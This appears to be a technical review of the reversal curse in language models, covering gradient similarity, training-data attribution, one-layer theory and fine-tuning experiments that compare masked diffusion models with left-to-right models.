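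Order also mattered in translation. For a query with an English passage followed by its Chinese translation, most of the 100 most influential texts also had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Chinese first reduced these texts' influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print in full, from the 52-billion-parameter model, shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. A score of 1 means adding the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, so these scores correspond to increases of about 12% and 3% in its probability. However, the Chinese text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting this as a rough baseline leaves 0.096 for the original order and 0.010 for the reversed one, which is close to the reported factor of ten.

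Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers process earlier words and its upper layers form predictions. Training on the two orders of a fact would then change different parameters, so the forward and reverse gradients would have few large entries in common and their inner product would be small.

Berglund and colleagues cite the word-order result as separate evidence for the reversal curse. It covers pretraining and translation, which their own experiments, based on fine-tuning with synthetic facts, did not. They agree that reversed texts seem to contribute only by making the answer's tokens more likely. They also note that the result depends on a series of approximations, which they find convincingly justified, and that it comes from private models.

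The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions describe a model's sensitivity near its final parameters, and could miss a nonlinear process by which the model learns to generalise across word orders. Berglund and colleagues trained their models, so any such process could have operated, but they found almost no transfer. Their test doesn't rule out such a process in pretraining, where models see far more text.

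### Similarity between examples and between tasks

*Stiffness* used gradient similarity mainly to study image classifiers. Over many pairs of examples, it averages either the cosine between the two gradients or the sign of their inner product. The sign version shows how consistently a small gradient step on one example lowers the loss on another.

Before training, a gradient step on one image lowered the loss on other images of the same class, but had no consistent effect on images of other classes. As training continued, steps on one class began to lower the loss on other classes too. In a network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, gradients were more similar between related classes, although the training labels did not include these groupings. Once the networks began to overfit, gradient similarity fell towards zero, even between training images of the same class. The language model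 BERT showed a similar decline within classes when fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between two sentences.

These results suggest two cautions for interpreting the forward–reverse cosine. First, a shared answer can raise the cosine between two queries, just as a shared target could explain much of the similarity between images of the same class before training. Second, similarity declines later in training, so a low cosine at that stage does not necessarily show that a model stores the two directions separately. The model may have memorised its training sentences so closely that a gradient step on one no longer helps even with a paraphrase of it.

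Researchers could check this by computing the cosine between the gradients for the forward query and for a paraphrase that keeps the same order. If that cosine is low too, word order is not the main problem. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses paraphrases in a similar way to test attribution methods, which score training examples by their effect on a model's output. In this test, a paraphrase's gradient should be closer to the original's gradient than to any other training example's.

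Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients of whole tasks in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* to find out when training on a secondary task would help with a main one. Their example has a single parameter $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ and a secondary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ increases, so the cosine similarity between their gradients is 1. At $\theta=5$, the main loss falls as $\theta$ increases but the secondary loss rises, so the cosine is -1. Because the cosine depends on the model's current parameters as well as on the tasks, Du and colleagues warn that it is a "local quantity" that cannot support global conclusions about learning.

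Du and colleagues' method uses the secondary task only when the cosine between its gradient and the main task's gradient is not negative. In one experiment, each task was to recognise a single kind of object. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. The method took about 15,000 steps to block the harmful tasks. When an agent learning to navigate a grid had a perfect teacher, the method did worse than following the teacher at every step while also learning from rewards. They attribute this to noise in the gradients, which made it hard to tell whether the teacher's advice was useful.

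In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting if their cosine is negative. They argue that conflict does harm mainly when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, because a step can then damage the task with the smaller gradient more than expected from the gradients. Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. It improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30% in absolute terms.

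*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions the reasoning behind PCGrad. PCGrad works well only if it processes the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a task's gradient is not always right. A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients correctly predicts that a small enough step on one task will raise the loss on the other, but these experiments give less reason to trust it to predict how training will end.

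### Adding up the steps

To estimate the effect of a whole training run, researchers can add up the effects of its steps. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* introduced a method for this called TracIn. In its ideal form, it records how much the loss on a test example falls each time the model trains on a particular training example. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

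$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_i),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z';\theta_i)\rangle,$$

where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the test example, and $\eta_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the learning rate and parameters at checkpoint $i$. If $z$ is a forward query and $z'$ the matching reverse query, the sum estimates how much forward training has reduced the reverse loss. An average of cosines cannot show this, because it leaves out the gradients' lengths.

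The underlying approximation worked well in a 240,000-parameter classifier of handwritten digits, where the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. A checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step sum than the final checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation.

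TracIn's test on mislabelled images is less relevant to transfer. In the test, 10% of the training images had wrong labels, and all the images were ranked by their influence on their own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. TracIn measures this self-influence using the inner product of an image's gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. The test therefore shows that mislabelled images tend to have long gradients, but does not check whether the angle between the gradients of two different examples predicts anything.

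The gradient cosine has had more direct success in data selection, where Xia and colleagues used it, with their correction for the Adam optimiser, to choose 5% of a dataset for fine-tuning. Models trained on this selection scored 2 to 5 points higher than those trained on a random 5%, and often beat models trained on the full dataset. The chosen examples tended to require the same kind of reasoning as the target task, even when they dealt with other topics. These results show that the scores are useful for choosing a large batch of examples, where errors in individual scores can cancel out. They are weaker evidence that the cosine is reliable for a single pair, such as the two directions of one fact.

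### How well the scores predict retraining

A stricter test is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the one predicted from the scores. To compute the linear datamodeling score, a common measure, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and record its performance on a query. They predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, then calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 subsets for GPT-2, each containing half of the training data.

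*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5-0.5B. AirRep, which compares texts using a representation optimised for attribution, gave the best predictions on all four datasets. Earlier methods based on representations had low correlations. Texts with similar representations in a model may therefore have little effect on each other in training.

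*DATE-LM* (2025) reports that attribution methods identified the training examples responsible for factual errors better than the baselines did. The training data contained deliberate errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. The researchers removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each affected entity and retrained the model, which then repeated the errors less often.

Retraining also offers some support for Chang and colleagues' one-step tail-patch test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 most influential examples, retrained from scratch, and concluded that tail-patch scores are a meaningful substitute for retraining, but it checked this on only four test samples.

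A more controlled study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. It trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the full dataset, and the other on the same data with all examples of a particular fact or grammatical construction removed. If only the first model learned the fact or construction, the removed examples were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

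The study tested three methods, including GradSim, which is the cosine similarity between compressed gradients with no correction for curvature. On average, the examples the methods ranked highly were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the fact or construction itself. The results varied with the property, model size and method.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier difficulties in tracing facts to training texts. In a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword-search formula that uses no gradients, was better than their own gradient method at finding texts that state a fact. A high gradient score is therefore weak evidence that two texts express the same fact. The scores may still measure the effects of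 training correctly, because the text that states a fact most clearly may not be the one that most increases the probability of the answer.

Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because results vary between runs and removing one of several near-copies may change nothing even if the copies together taught the model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies such redundancy as one reason attribution methods perform poorly. Redundancy would be a serious problem in Berglund and colleagues' dataset, which has many paraphrases of each fact. A fair test there would remove all the forward sentences about a fact, retrain the model, and compare the change in its reverse answer with the forward–reverse score. None of these retraining studies tested reversed facts.

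## Left-to-right models and why forward training does not help the reverse query

In a one-layer left-to-right model, the gradients of the forward and reverse queries are simple enough to write out in full, and they barely overlap. A forward training step changes what the model predicts after reading A, while the reverse query depends on what it predicts after reading B.

### The storage matrix and its gradient

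A one-layer model scores each possible next token by adding up the support it gets from the tokens in the prompt. The storage matrix $Y$ holds these amounts of support, and its entry $Y(C,x)$ is how strongly the input token $x$ supports the output token $C$. The model weights each input token's support by the attention that token receives. If $a_x$ is the total attention on all copies of $x$ in the prompt, the score of $C$, also called its logit, is

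$$z_C = \sum_x Y(C,x)\,a_x.$$

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

The gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$ takes two steps. First, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit $z_C$ is the output error $p_C - e_C$, where $e$ is the one-hot target, a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Second, raising $Y(C,x)$ by a small amount raises $z_C$ by $a_x$ times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

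$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y(C,x)} = (p_C - e_C)\,a_x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_Y\mathcal{L} = (p-e)\,a^{\top}.$$

The gradient is an outer product, a table made by multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. Each column is the same error vector, scaled by the attention on that column's token. If a token is missing from the prompt, its attention is 0, so a training step does not change its column.

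The inner product of two outer products is the product of the two separate inner products, and the lengths multiply in the same way. The gradient cosine therefore splits into two factors:

$$\cos(\nabla_Y\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}, \nabla_Y\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}) = \cos(p_{\text{fwd}}-e_{\text{fwd}},\; p_{\text{rev}}-e_{\text{rev}})\times\cos(a_{\text{fwd}}, a_{\text{rev}}).$$

Jeon and colleagues derive this for masked models, where both queries have the same target, but the algebra also holds when the targets differ. Attention weights are never negative, so the attention cosine lies between 0 and 1. The result therefore has the same sign as the error cosine and shrinks as the attention cosine approaches 0.

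### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, "Alice", "Bob", "Carol" and "married", and a model whose storage matrix starts at zero, so it gives every token a probability of 0.25. In the simplest case, the training text is "Alice Bob". The forward query has the context "Alice" and the target "Bob", and the reverse query has the context "Bob" and the target "Alice".

With one token in the context, all the attention goes to it. The forward gradient has the entries $(0.25, -0.75, 0.25, 0.25)$ in Alice's column, and the reverse gradient has $(-0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ in Bob's column. All other entries are zero. No entry is nonzero in both gradients, so the attention cosine and the gradient cosine are both exactly 0. One forward step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of "Bob" after "Alice" from 25% to 47.5% but leaves the probability of "Alice" after "Bob"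 at 25%.

More training does not change this, because the attention cosine is 0 whatever the model predicts. Jeon and colleagues prove the general result for two-token sequences, starting from a storage matrix of zeros and treating training as a continuous series of tiny steps. The forward probability approaches 1, while the reverse probability remains exactly $1/V$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Forward training fills in $Y(B,A)$, but the reverse query needs $Y(A,B)$, in a column that no forward step ever reaches. (A masked diffusion model can see "Bob" while it predicts "Alice", so its training does reach that column.)

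Real prompts share words. Suppose the training sentence is "Alice married Bob", so the contexts are "Alice married" and "Bob married", and that each token in a context gets half the attention. The two attention vectors now overlap at "married", and their cosine is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5^2+0.5^2} = 0.5.$$

At uniform predictions, the inner product of the two errors is $1/V - 2/V = -1/V$, and each error has a squared length of $1 - 1/V$. The error cosine is therefore $-1/(V-1)$, and the gradient cosine is

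$$\cos(\nabla_Y\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}, \nabla_Y\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}) = -\frac{0.5}{V-1}.$$

For four tokens this is $-1/6$, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 it is about $-0.00001$. These values are calculated from the simplified model, not measured in a trained network. The negative sign comes from the column for "married", where the forward step raises the probability that "Bob" comes next and lowers the probability of every other token, including "Alice". In the four-token model, a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the reverse probability from 25% to about 23.3%. With a realistic vocabulary, the effect is far too small to notice.

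Many inverse relations use different words, such as "child" and "parent", so only common words like "is" contribute to the overlap. The cosine can also turn positive during training without the model learning the reverse fact. Suppose the model gives "Carol" too much probability on both queries, as it did with "the" on the two unrelated questions earlier. The cosine between the errors is then 0.2, and the gradient cosine is about 0.1 because half the attention is on a shared word. A forward step would then help the reverse query, but only by making "Carol" less likely after "married".

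### Proofs that the reverse probability stays at chance

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first analysis of this kind. (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, who trained small models on family relations, are a different group.) It studies two simplified left-to-right models. For both, some or most of the training facts appear in both orders, so the model has a chance to learn that one order implies the other.

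Their bilinear model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents it, and the logit of $y$ after $x$ is $x^{\top}\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is the only thing that training changes. The training set contains $n-1$ pairs in both orders and one pair, $(x_1,y_1)$, in the forward order only. The test is to predict $x_1$ from $y_1$. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any small $\epsilon$, if $d$ is large enough, then with high probability

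$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time $t$ in training. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, a thousandfold fall in the training loss guarantees that the reverse loss keeps at least 93% of its starting value. For a vocabulary of 800, that would take the correct answer from 1 chance in 800 to about 1 in 510 at best.

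The bound allows a little transfer, and the outer-product formula suggests where it comes from. The gradient for the bilinear model is also an outer product, of the input's embedding and an error expressed in embeddings. The inner product of two random embeddings is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. At the start of training with a large vocabulary, both factors of the gradient cosine are close to this inner product, so the cosine is close to the square of that product and averages about $1/d$, or 0.0013 with 768 dimensions. More dimensions make the cosine smaller, which fits the theorem's requirement of a large $d$.

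The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Some pairs appear in both orders and others in only one. Zhu and colleagues assume that the storage matrix starts at zero, that its entries are trained directly as independent parameters, and that the model learns from one sentence at a time. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained order. In the untrained order it never exceeds $1/V$ because, as in the two-token example, B's column is still all zeros if B has appeared only as an answer.

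This model is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the last token of the prompt determines where attention goes but receives none itself. In "A →" the last token is the arrow, so A gets all the attention and the arrow has no effect on the prediction. The model therefore gives the same answer after "A →" as after "A ←", and it cannot learn from the two-way pairs that the arrows are inverses. The theorem shows that a fact stored in one column does not spread to another, but it is little evidence about whether a model that does use relation words could learn the general rule.

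Zhu and colleagues partly address this with four-token sentences, in which two tokens together mean something like "is the friend of". The model can now attend to the name or to the first relation token. They argue from earlier work on one-layer transformers that attention shifts towards the distinctive name and away from the relation token, which appears in every sentence. The reverse probability again stays at or below $1/V$. This proof needs a further simplification, which is to apply the training steps to a combination of the storage and attention weights rather than to the storage matrix itself.

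### Asymmetric weights in deeper models

Zhu and colleagues then trained full transformers from scratch to test whether the pattern holds with more layers. Their main model had the GPT-2 architecture with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. Its data came from 200 pairs of made-up entities, with each entity a single token. The model trained on both orders for 140 pairs and on one randomly chosen order for the other 60. After 3,000 passes through the data, it had learned the training sentences almost perfectly. It did no better than a uniform random guess on the missing orders, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of the right answer sometimes fell below its starting value.

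A deep model has no single storage matrix, so the logits it gave each possible partner when shown one entity token served as a substitute. The correct partner had a high logit in both directions for pairs trained in both orders, but for pairs trained in one order, its logit was high in that direction and close to zero in the other. The one-layer theory predicts this asymmetry, and observing it in the logits is stronger evidence than wrong answers alone.

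The failure persisted with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with names of two or three tokens, and with embeddings frozen at their random starting values. It also persisted when the position encoding was removed or replaced with RoPE, a relative position encoding that changes attention scores by distance but not the content carried by each token. A left-to-right model with RoPE uses the same stored content wherever a word appears, but that does not help if forward training never stores the needed link.

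These experiments recorded probabilities and logits, not gradients. A logit that ends near zero means the effects of all the training steps summed to roughly zero. It does not show that the gradient cosine was near zero at each step, since small positive and negative effects could have cancelled.

Strengthening the reverse link with every forward step would also have a drawback. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both directions alike would teach a model trained on "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". A useful model has to recall the fact in the reverse direction without learning to reverse the word order.

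### What shared embeddings and deeper layers could change

The exact zero in the worked example depends on treating each entry of $Y$ as a separate parameter. In a real one-layer transformer, $Y$ is a product of three matrices, $Y = W_U W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ holds the input embeddings, the value matrix $W_V$ transforms them, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Changing one entry of $W_V$ changes many entries of $Y$, so a gradient step on Alice's column can also change Bob's. Jeon and colleagues state that training $Y$ directly does not exactly reproduce the training of its factors.

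The gradient for $W_V$ is also an outer product, here of the average embedding of the attended tokens and the output error passed back through $W_U$. For the contexts "Alice" and "Bob", the cosine between the two names' embeddings replaces the attention cosine of 0. If the embedding cosine is 0.3, up to 30% of the error cosine carries over to the gradient cosine for this matrix. The result can be positive or negative, because the error cosine can be either. In the trained models that Zhu and colleagues examined, most pairs of entity embeddings remained nearly perpendicular, even with far fewer dimensions than tokens, but those entities were arbitrary symbols. In a model pretrained on ordinary text, names of the same kind may well have similar embeddings, which would raise the overlap for unrelated people as much as for a married couple.

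Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, as Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model does before they simplify it. In these models, learning to predict "Bob" after "Alice" changes the output vector for "Bob", which is also the input vector when "Bob" appears in a prompt. Forward training can therefore affect the reverse query, but nothing in the formula guarantees that the change makes "Alice" more likely.

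Shared tokens have a more visible effect. In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained models on "A → B" and "B → C" and tested whether they could go directly from A to C. The models failed when each entity had a separate token, but succeeded when all three entities in a chain contained the same identifying token, because they could learn to copy that token into the answer. The same could happen with reversals if the two names share a surname, as Craig and Chris Hemsworth do.

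Deeper networks add more routes by which forward training could affect the reverse query. The gradient for an ordinary weight matrix is a sum over prompt positions, where each term is the outer product of the layer's input and the error passed back to its output. The forward and reverse queries use the same upper layers, so their gradients will rarely be exactly perpendicular. Their overlap depends on how similarly those layers represent "Alice" and "Bob". Left-to-right training does not prevent similar representations, but the reversal experiments suggest that they don't usually develop on their own.

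### Adding sentences of the form "A is A"

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) supplies the missing gradient directly by training a left-to-right model on reversed text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) instead adds sentences that state no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

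Ma and colleagues' theory uses a one-layer transformer that gives the name and the relation word half the attention each. Suppose the training facts link wives to husbands. If we leave out the relation words, the storage matrix has four blocks, one for each combination of input and output. Forward training fills the block from wives to husbands. The reverse query depends on the block from husbands to wives, which they prove forward training leaves at zero. Every wife then has the same score for a given husband, so the model cannot pick out the right one.

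With the added sentences, training also has to fill the two blocks that link each name to itself. The fourth block then fills without any reversed facts. Many storage matrices fit the training data perfectly, but when gradient descent trains a product of two matrices, it tends towards one with a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm is low when the rows of a matrix resemble one another, so that a few shared patterns can produce all of them.

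A small version of the problem shows the effect. Let the columns be the inputs "Alice" and "Bob", let the rows be the same two names as outputs, and let $g$ be the missing link from Bob to Alice. The matrices with and without the added sentences are

$$Y_{\text{forward only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y_{\text{with identity}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

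The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + |g|$, which is lowest when $g = 0$. The nuclear norm of the second is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ when $g = 0$ but falls to 2 when $g = 1$. Once the other three links exist, adding the fourth makes the two rows identical, which reduces the matrix to rank 1. For the full model, Ma and colleagues prove that the link to the correct wife is stronger than the link to any other, provided the lowest-norm solution is unique.

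This result depends on $Y$ being a product. If the entries of $Y$ were separate parameters, as in the worked example, Bob's column would receive a gradient only from "Bob is Bob". If those entries started at zero, that gradient would lower the logits of Alice, Carol and everyone else equally, so Alice would gain no advantage. The positive result therefore does not contradict the 2024 theorem, which concerns different training data and a storage matrix trained directly.

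The proof also assumes that the model knows something about what the relations mean. When every entry of the small matrix is 1, "Bob" supports "Bob" as strongly as "Alice", so only the relation word can separate them. Ma and colleagues set the embedding of the reverse relation to the exact negative of the forward one. Training on "husband" teaches the model to favour husbands over wives, so the word "wife" makes it favour wives over husbands. They justify this as an idealised version of what pretraining teaches, citing the finding that relations between words often correspond to directions in embedding space. Nothing in forward facts alone would lead a model trained from scratch to learn this arrangement.

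### How well it works in a pretrained model

In a one-layer test with ten pairs, the model answered all the reverse queries correctly with the added sentences, and stayed at its starting level without them. The trained weights also had the block structure that the theory predicts. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched husband–wife pairs and, separately, on 100 parent–child pairs. With forward facts alone, reverse accuracy stayed around zero. With their modified data it rose to nearly 50% on both tasks. (The paper's abstract gives 40%.)

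The version that produced this result used the question "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice", and "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob". It also repeated each forward fact six times, worded as "The name of Alice's husband is?". A version that used sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" in place of the first question never led to correct reversals in the pretrained model.

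After the rewording, the model has to transfer a property from one description to another. It learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. It then has to infer that the wife of "Bob" is also Alice. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and then inferring that another person who lives in Japan also speaks it.

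The reworded sentence is a bigger hint than "A is A" because it contains the reverse relation word, "wife", and trains the model to produce Alice's name as the answer. This could remove the kind of output bias that Lampinen and colleagues found, where a model is biased against names it was never trained to produce. But removing that bias cannot explain most of the improvement, because a model that had learned only to answer with one of the 100 wives would be right about 1% of the time. No training sentence places Bob's name before Alice's, so an accuracy near 50% requires transfer from the forward facts.

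However, the transfer is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a one-token number, but about 10% for names of three tokens. It also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and favours a low nuclear norm in products of matrices. Accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. A peak at the middle value is compatible with the theory, since strong weight decay can also interfere with learning the facts. The training batches kept all the sentences about each couple together, which may also have helped, but Ma and colleagues do not test this separately.

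Ma and colleagues report accuracies, losses and, for the one-layer model, the learned weights, but no gradient cosines. Their theory does not determine the cosine, because it describes where training ends rather than the effect of a single step. The cosine could also be misleading during part of fine-tuning. Within a few steps, the fine-tuned model learned to copy the name in the question, answering "Bob" nearly every time it was asked for Bob's wife. Suppose it also answered "Alice" when asked for Alice's husband. Ignoring all other tokens, the output errors for Alice and Bob would be $(1,-1)$ on the forward query and $(-1,1)$ on the reverse one, with a cosine of -1. A forward step would then make the reverse answer worse through weights that treat the two names alike, but could make it better through the weights responsible for copying, because both queries improve when the model copies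 less.

The training sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is?" shares its answer and most of its wording with the reverse query, "The wife of Bob is?", so it is more informative to compare the reverse query with the forward fact, "The name of Alice's husband is?", using another couple's forward fact as the control.

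## Fine-tuning the large models LLaDA and Dream on one-directional facts

LLaDA and Dream have many layers and had already learned from large amounts of text, so results from a one-layer model guarantee little about them. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned both models on facts in one order and looked for the three signs they had found in their one-layer masked diffusion model: correlated attention to the evidence in both orders, a positive cosine between the forward and reverse gradients, and a rising probability of the right answer to the reverse query. Both models showed all three. This is good evidence that the models carry facts over to the other order, but much weaker evidence that the gradient cosine explains why.

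### The training runs

The gradient measurements use the Parent–Child dataset, which has 250 pairs adapted from Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts. In parent-to-child training, a typical prompt is "Craig Hemsworth's child is", with the completion "Chris Hemsworth". The reverse test is "Chris Hemsworth's parent is". Jeon and colleagues also trained models from child to parent, which swaps the training and test prompts.

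They trained LoRA adapters for the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of eight. At that batch size, 150 passes through 250 pairs take about 4,700 steps. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Each run took seven to eight hours on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, so other groups could repeat the work with little compute.

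For parent-to-child training, the gradient comparison uses the forward query "BLANK's child is Tom Holland" and the reverse query "Tom Holland's parent is BLANK". The model must predict the parent in both. In the forward accuracy test, it must predict the child instead, so forward accuracy does not measure how well the model has learned the forward query used for the gradients. Jeon and colleagues' explanation also requires that fine-tuning sometimes hides the parent's name, because otherwise the model is never trained on that forward query.

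### Signals during training

In a one-layer masked diffusion model, forward training stores a link from Tom Holland to his parent, but the model can use the link on the reverse query only if the blank attends to his name. The gradient cosine there is the error cosine times the attention cosine, so theory predicts a positive value when the two queries share a target and attend to the same evidence. Jeon and colleagues therefore measured how the attention scores from the blank to the evidence name correlate between the forward and reverse orders. In LLaDA the correlation was positive across the distances they tried. The gradient cosine and gradient inner product also stayed positive. The first version of the paper plots the inner product over the epochs, averaged over the three seeds. The probability of the right name on the reverse query rose steadily during training but remained below the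 forward probability.

In the text, Jeon and colleagues give only the sign of these correlations, inner products and cosines for the large models. For the one-layer model, they also report that the cosine is above 0.6. The sign alone is not very informative here, because two queries with the same target have output errors with a cosine of at least 0.5 even if they concern unrelated facts. Cosines of 0.05 and 0.8 are both positive but would suggest very different amounts of overlap.

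They conclude that the feed-forward layers and the attention-score weights do not cancel the alignment the theory predicts. If the adapters were only on the attention projections, as in the first version, the cosine includes no gradients for the feed-forward weights, so it cannot support the conclusion about the feed-forward layers. Measuring the cosine separately for two groups of adapters would be more informative. The theory predicts a positive cosine for the weights that determine what a token contributes once the model attends to it, and makes a less definite prediction for the weights that determine where attention goes.

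Dream's signals were also positive, but weaker and less uniform than LLaDA's. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream may have kept some left-to-right bias because its developers converted it from a left-to-right model, but they say their experiments do not isolate this cause. Testing this would require two masked diffusion models with the same architecture and training data, one converted from a left-to-right model and the other trained from scratch.

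### Accuracy in both directions

Jeon and colleagues gave the same forward-only training to three left-to-right models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three seeds, with forward accuracy first and reverse accuracy second.

| Model | Parent to child | Child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 76.7 / 48.3 | 87.7 / 43.7 | 92.3 / 81.5 |
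| Dream-7B | 62.0 / 50.0 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 83.0 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9 / 15.9 | 95.9 / 6.9 | 87.3 / 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.9 / 0.5 | 89.0 / 1.4 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.0 / 3.0 | 100.0 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

The left-to-right models learned the forward facts at least as well in most cases, so weak forward learning does not explain their poor reverse scores. Variation between seeds does not explain them either, since LLaDA's reverse accuracy on the parent–child facts ranged from 38% to 59% over six runs, while Llama's best run reached 19%. The first version of the paper mentions logging the best forward and reverse accuracies among checkpoints saved every 10 epochs. If the table reports those, every model's scores are slightly inflated, and a model's two scores may come from different checkpoints. Neither effect could produce gaps of more than 30 points.

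Jeon and colleagues included Qwen-3.5 to see whether a model built for reasoning would escape the reversal curse, but they limited every answer to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. Qwen-3.5 could not recall the reversed facts directly, and whether it could have worked them out remains untested.

The T-REx dataset pairs facts with Wikipedia text. Jeon and colleagues' adaptation has 90 entities and six relations, and their printed example, about the capital of "Helvane", uses invented place names. LLaDA's reverse accuracy on this adaptation was more than twice Dream's. This could be another effect of Dream's left-to-right origins, but LLaDA's learning rate was also ten times higher (0.0002 versus 0.00002). On the parent–child facts, where both models had the same learning rate, Dream's reverse accuracy was slightly higher than LLaDA's.

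The last dataset has ten invented people from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, with 30 descriptions each. After training from names to descriptions, LLaDA gave the right name for 99.5% of the descriptions, compared with 3.5% for Llama and 2.2% for Qwen-2.5. Picking one of the ten names at random would score 10%, so the left-to-right models probably answered with something other than one of these names most of the time. They had been trained to produce descriptions, not names, and Lampinen and colleagues found a similar bias in Gemini.

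Masked training can remove this bias by making the model practise the names too. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise found that successful reversal requires training the model to predict the first-named entity. But a model cannot learn which name belongs to which description just by practising ten names, so LLaDA's near-perfect score requires real transfer from the trained direction to the reverse.

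After training from descriptions to names, LLaDA reproduced a correct description 41.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for Llama and 1.5% for Qwen-2.5. Descriptions were harder to reproduce than names for both LLaDA and GPT-3.

### Knowledge from pretraining

The parents and children in the gradient experiments are real people, so LLaDA and Dream may have been trained on text about Tom Holland's father before fine-tuning, perhaps in both orders. Fine-tuning could then have taught them the expected form of answer and made a fact they had already learned easier to retrieve. That would also raise the probability of the right name, even if training on the forward order taught them nothing new about the reverse order.

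The accuracies can be used to roughly check this explanation. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model was much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity given the parent. If the models relied mainly on pretraining, reverse accuracy should be clearly higher after parent-to-child training, where the reverse question asks for a celebrity's parent. Llama fits this pattern, with 15.9% after parent-to-child training and 6.9% after child-to-parent training. LLaDA's difference is only 4.6 points, well within the variation between seeds, and Dream's is in the opposite direction. Pretraining probably contributed to the masked models' success but is unlikely to account for most of it.

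The invented people give cleaner evidence of transfer, since a model could have read about them in pretraining only if its training data included the 2023 dataset. Jeon and colleagues report accuracy for these people but measured gradients on the parent–child facts. Repeating the gradient measurements on the invented people would remove most of the doubt about pretraining. Reporting each model's reverse accuracy on the parent–child facts before fine-tuning would be simpler and would provide a baseline.

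### From gradient alignment to transfer

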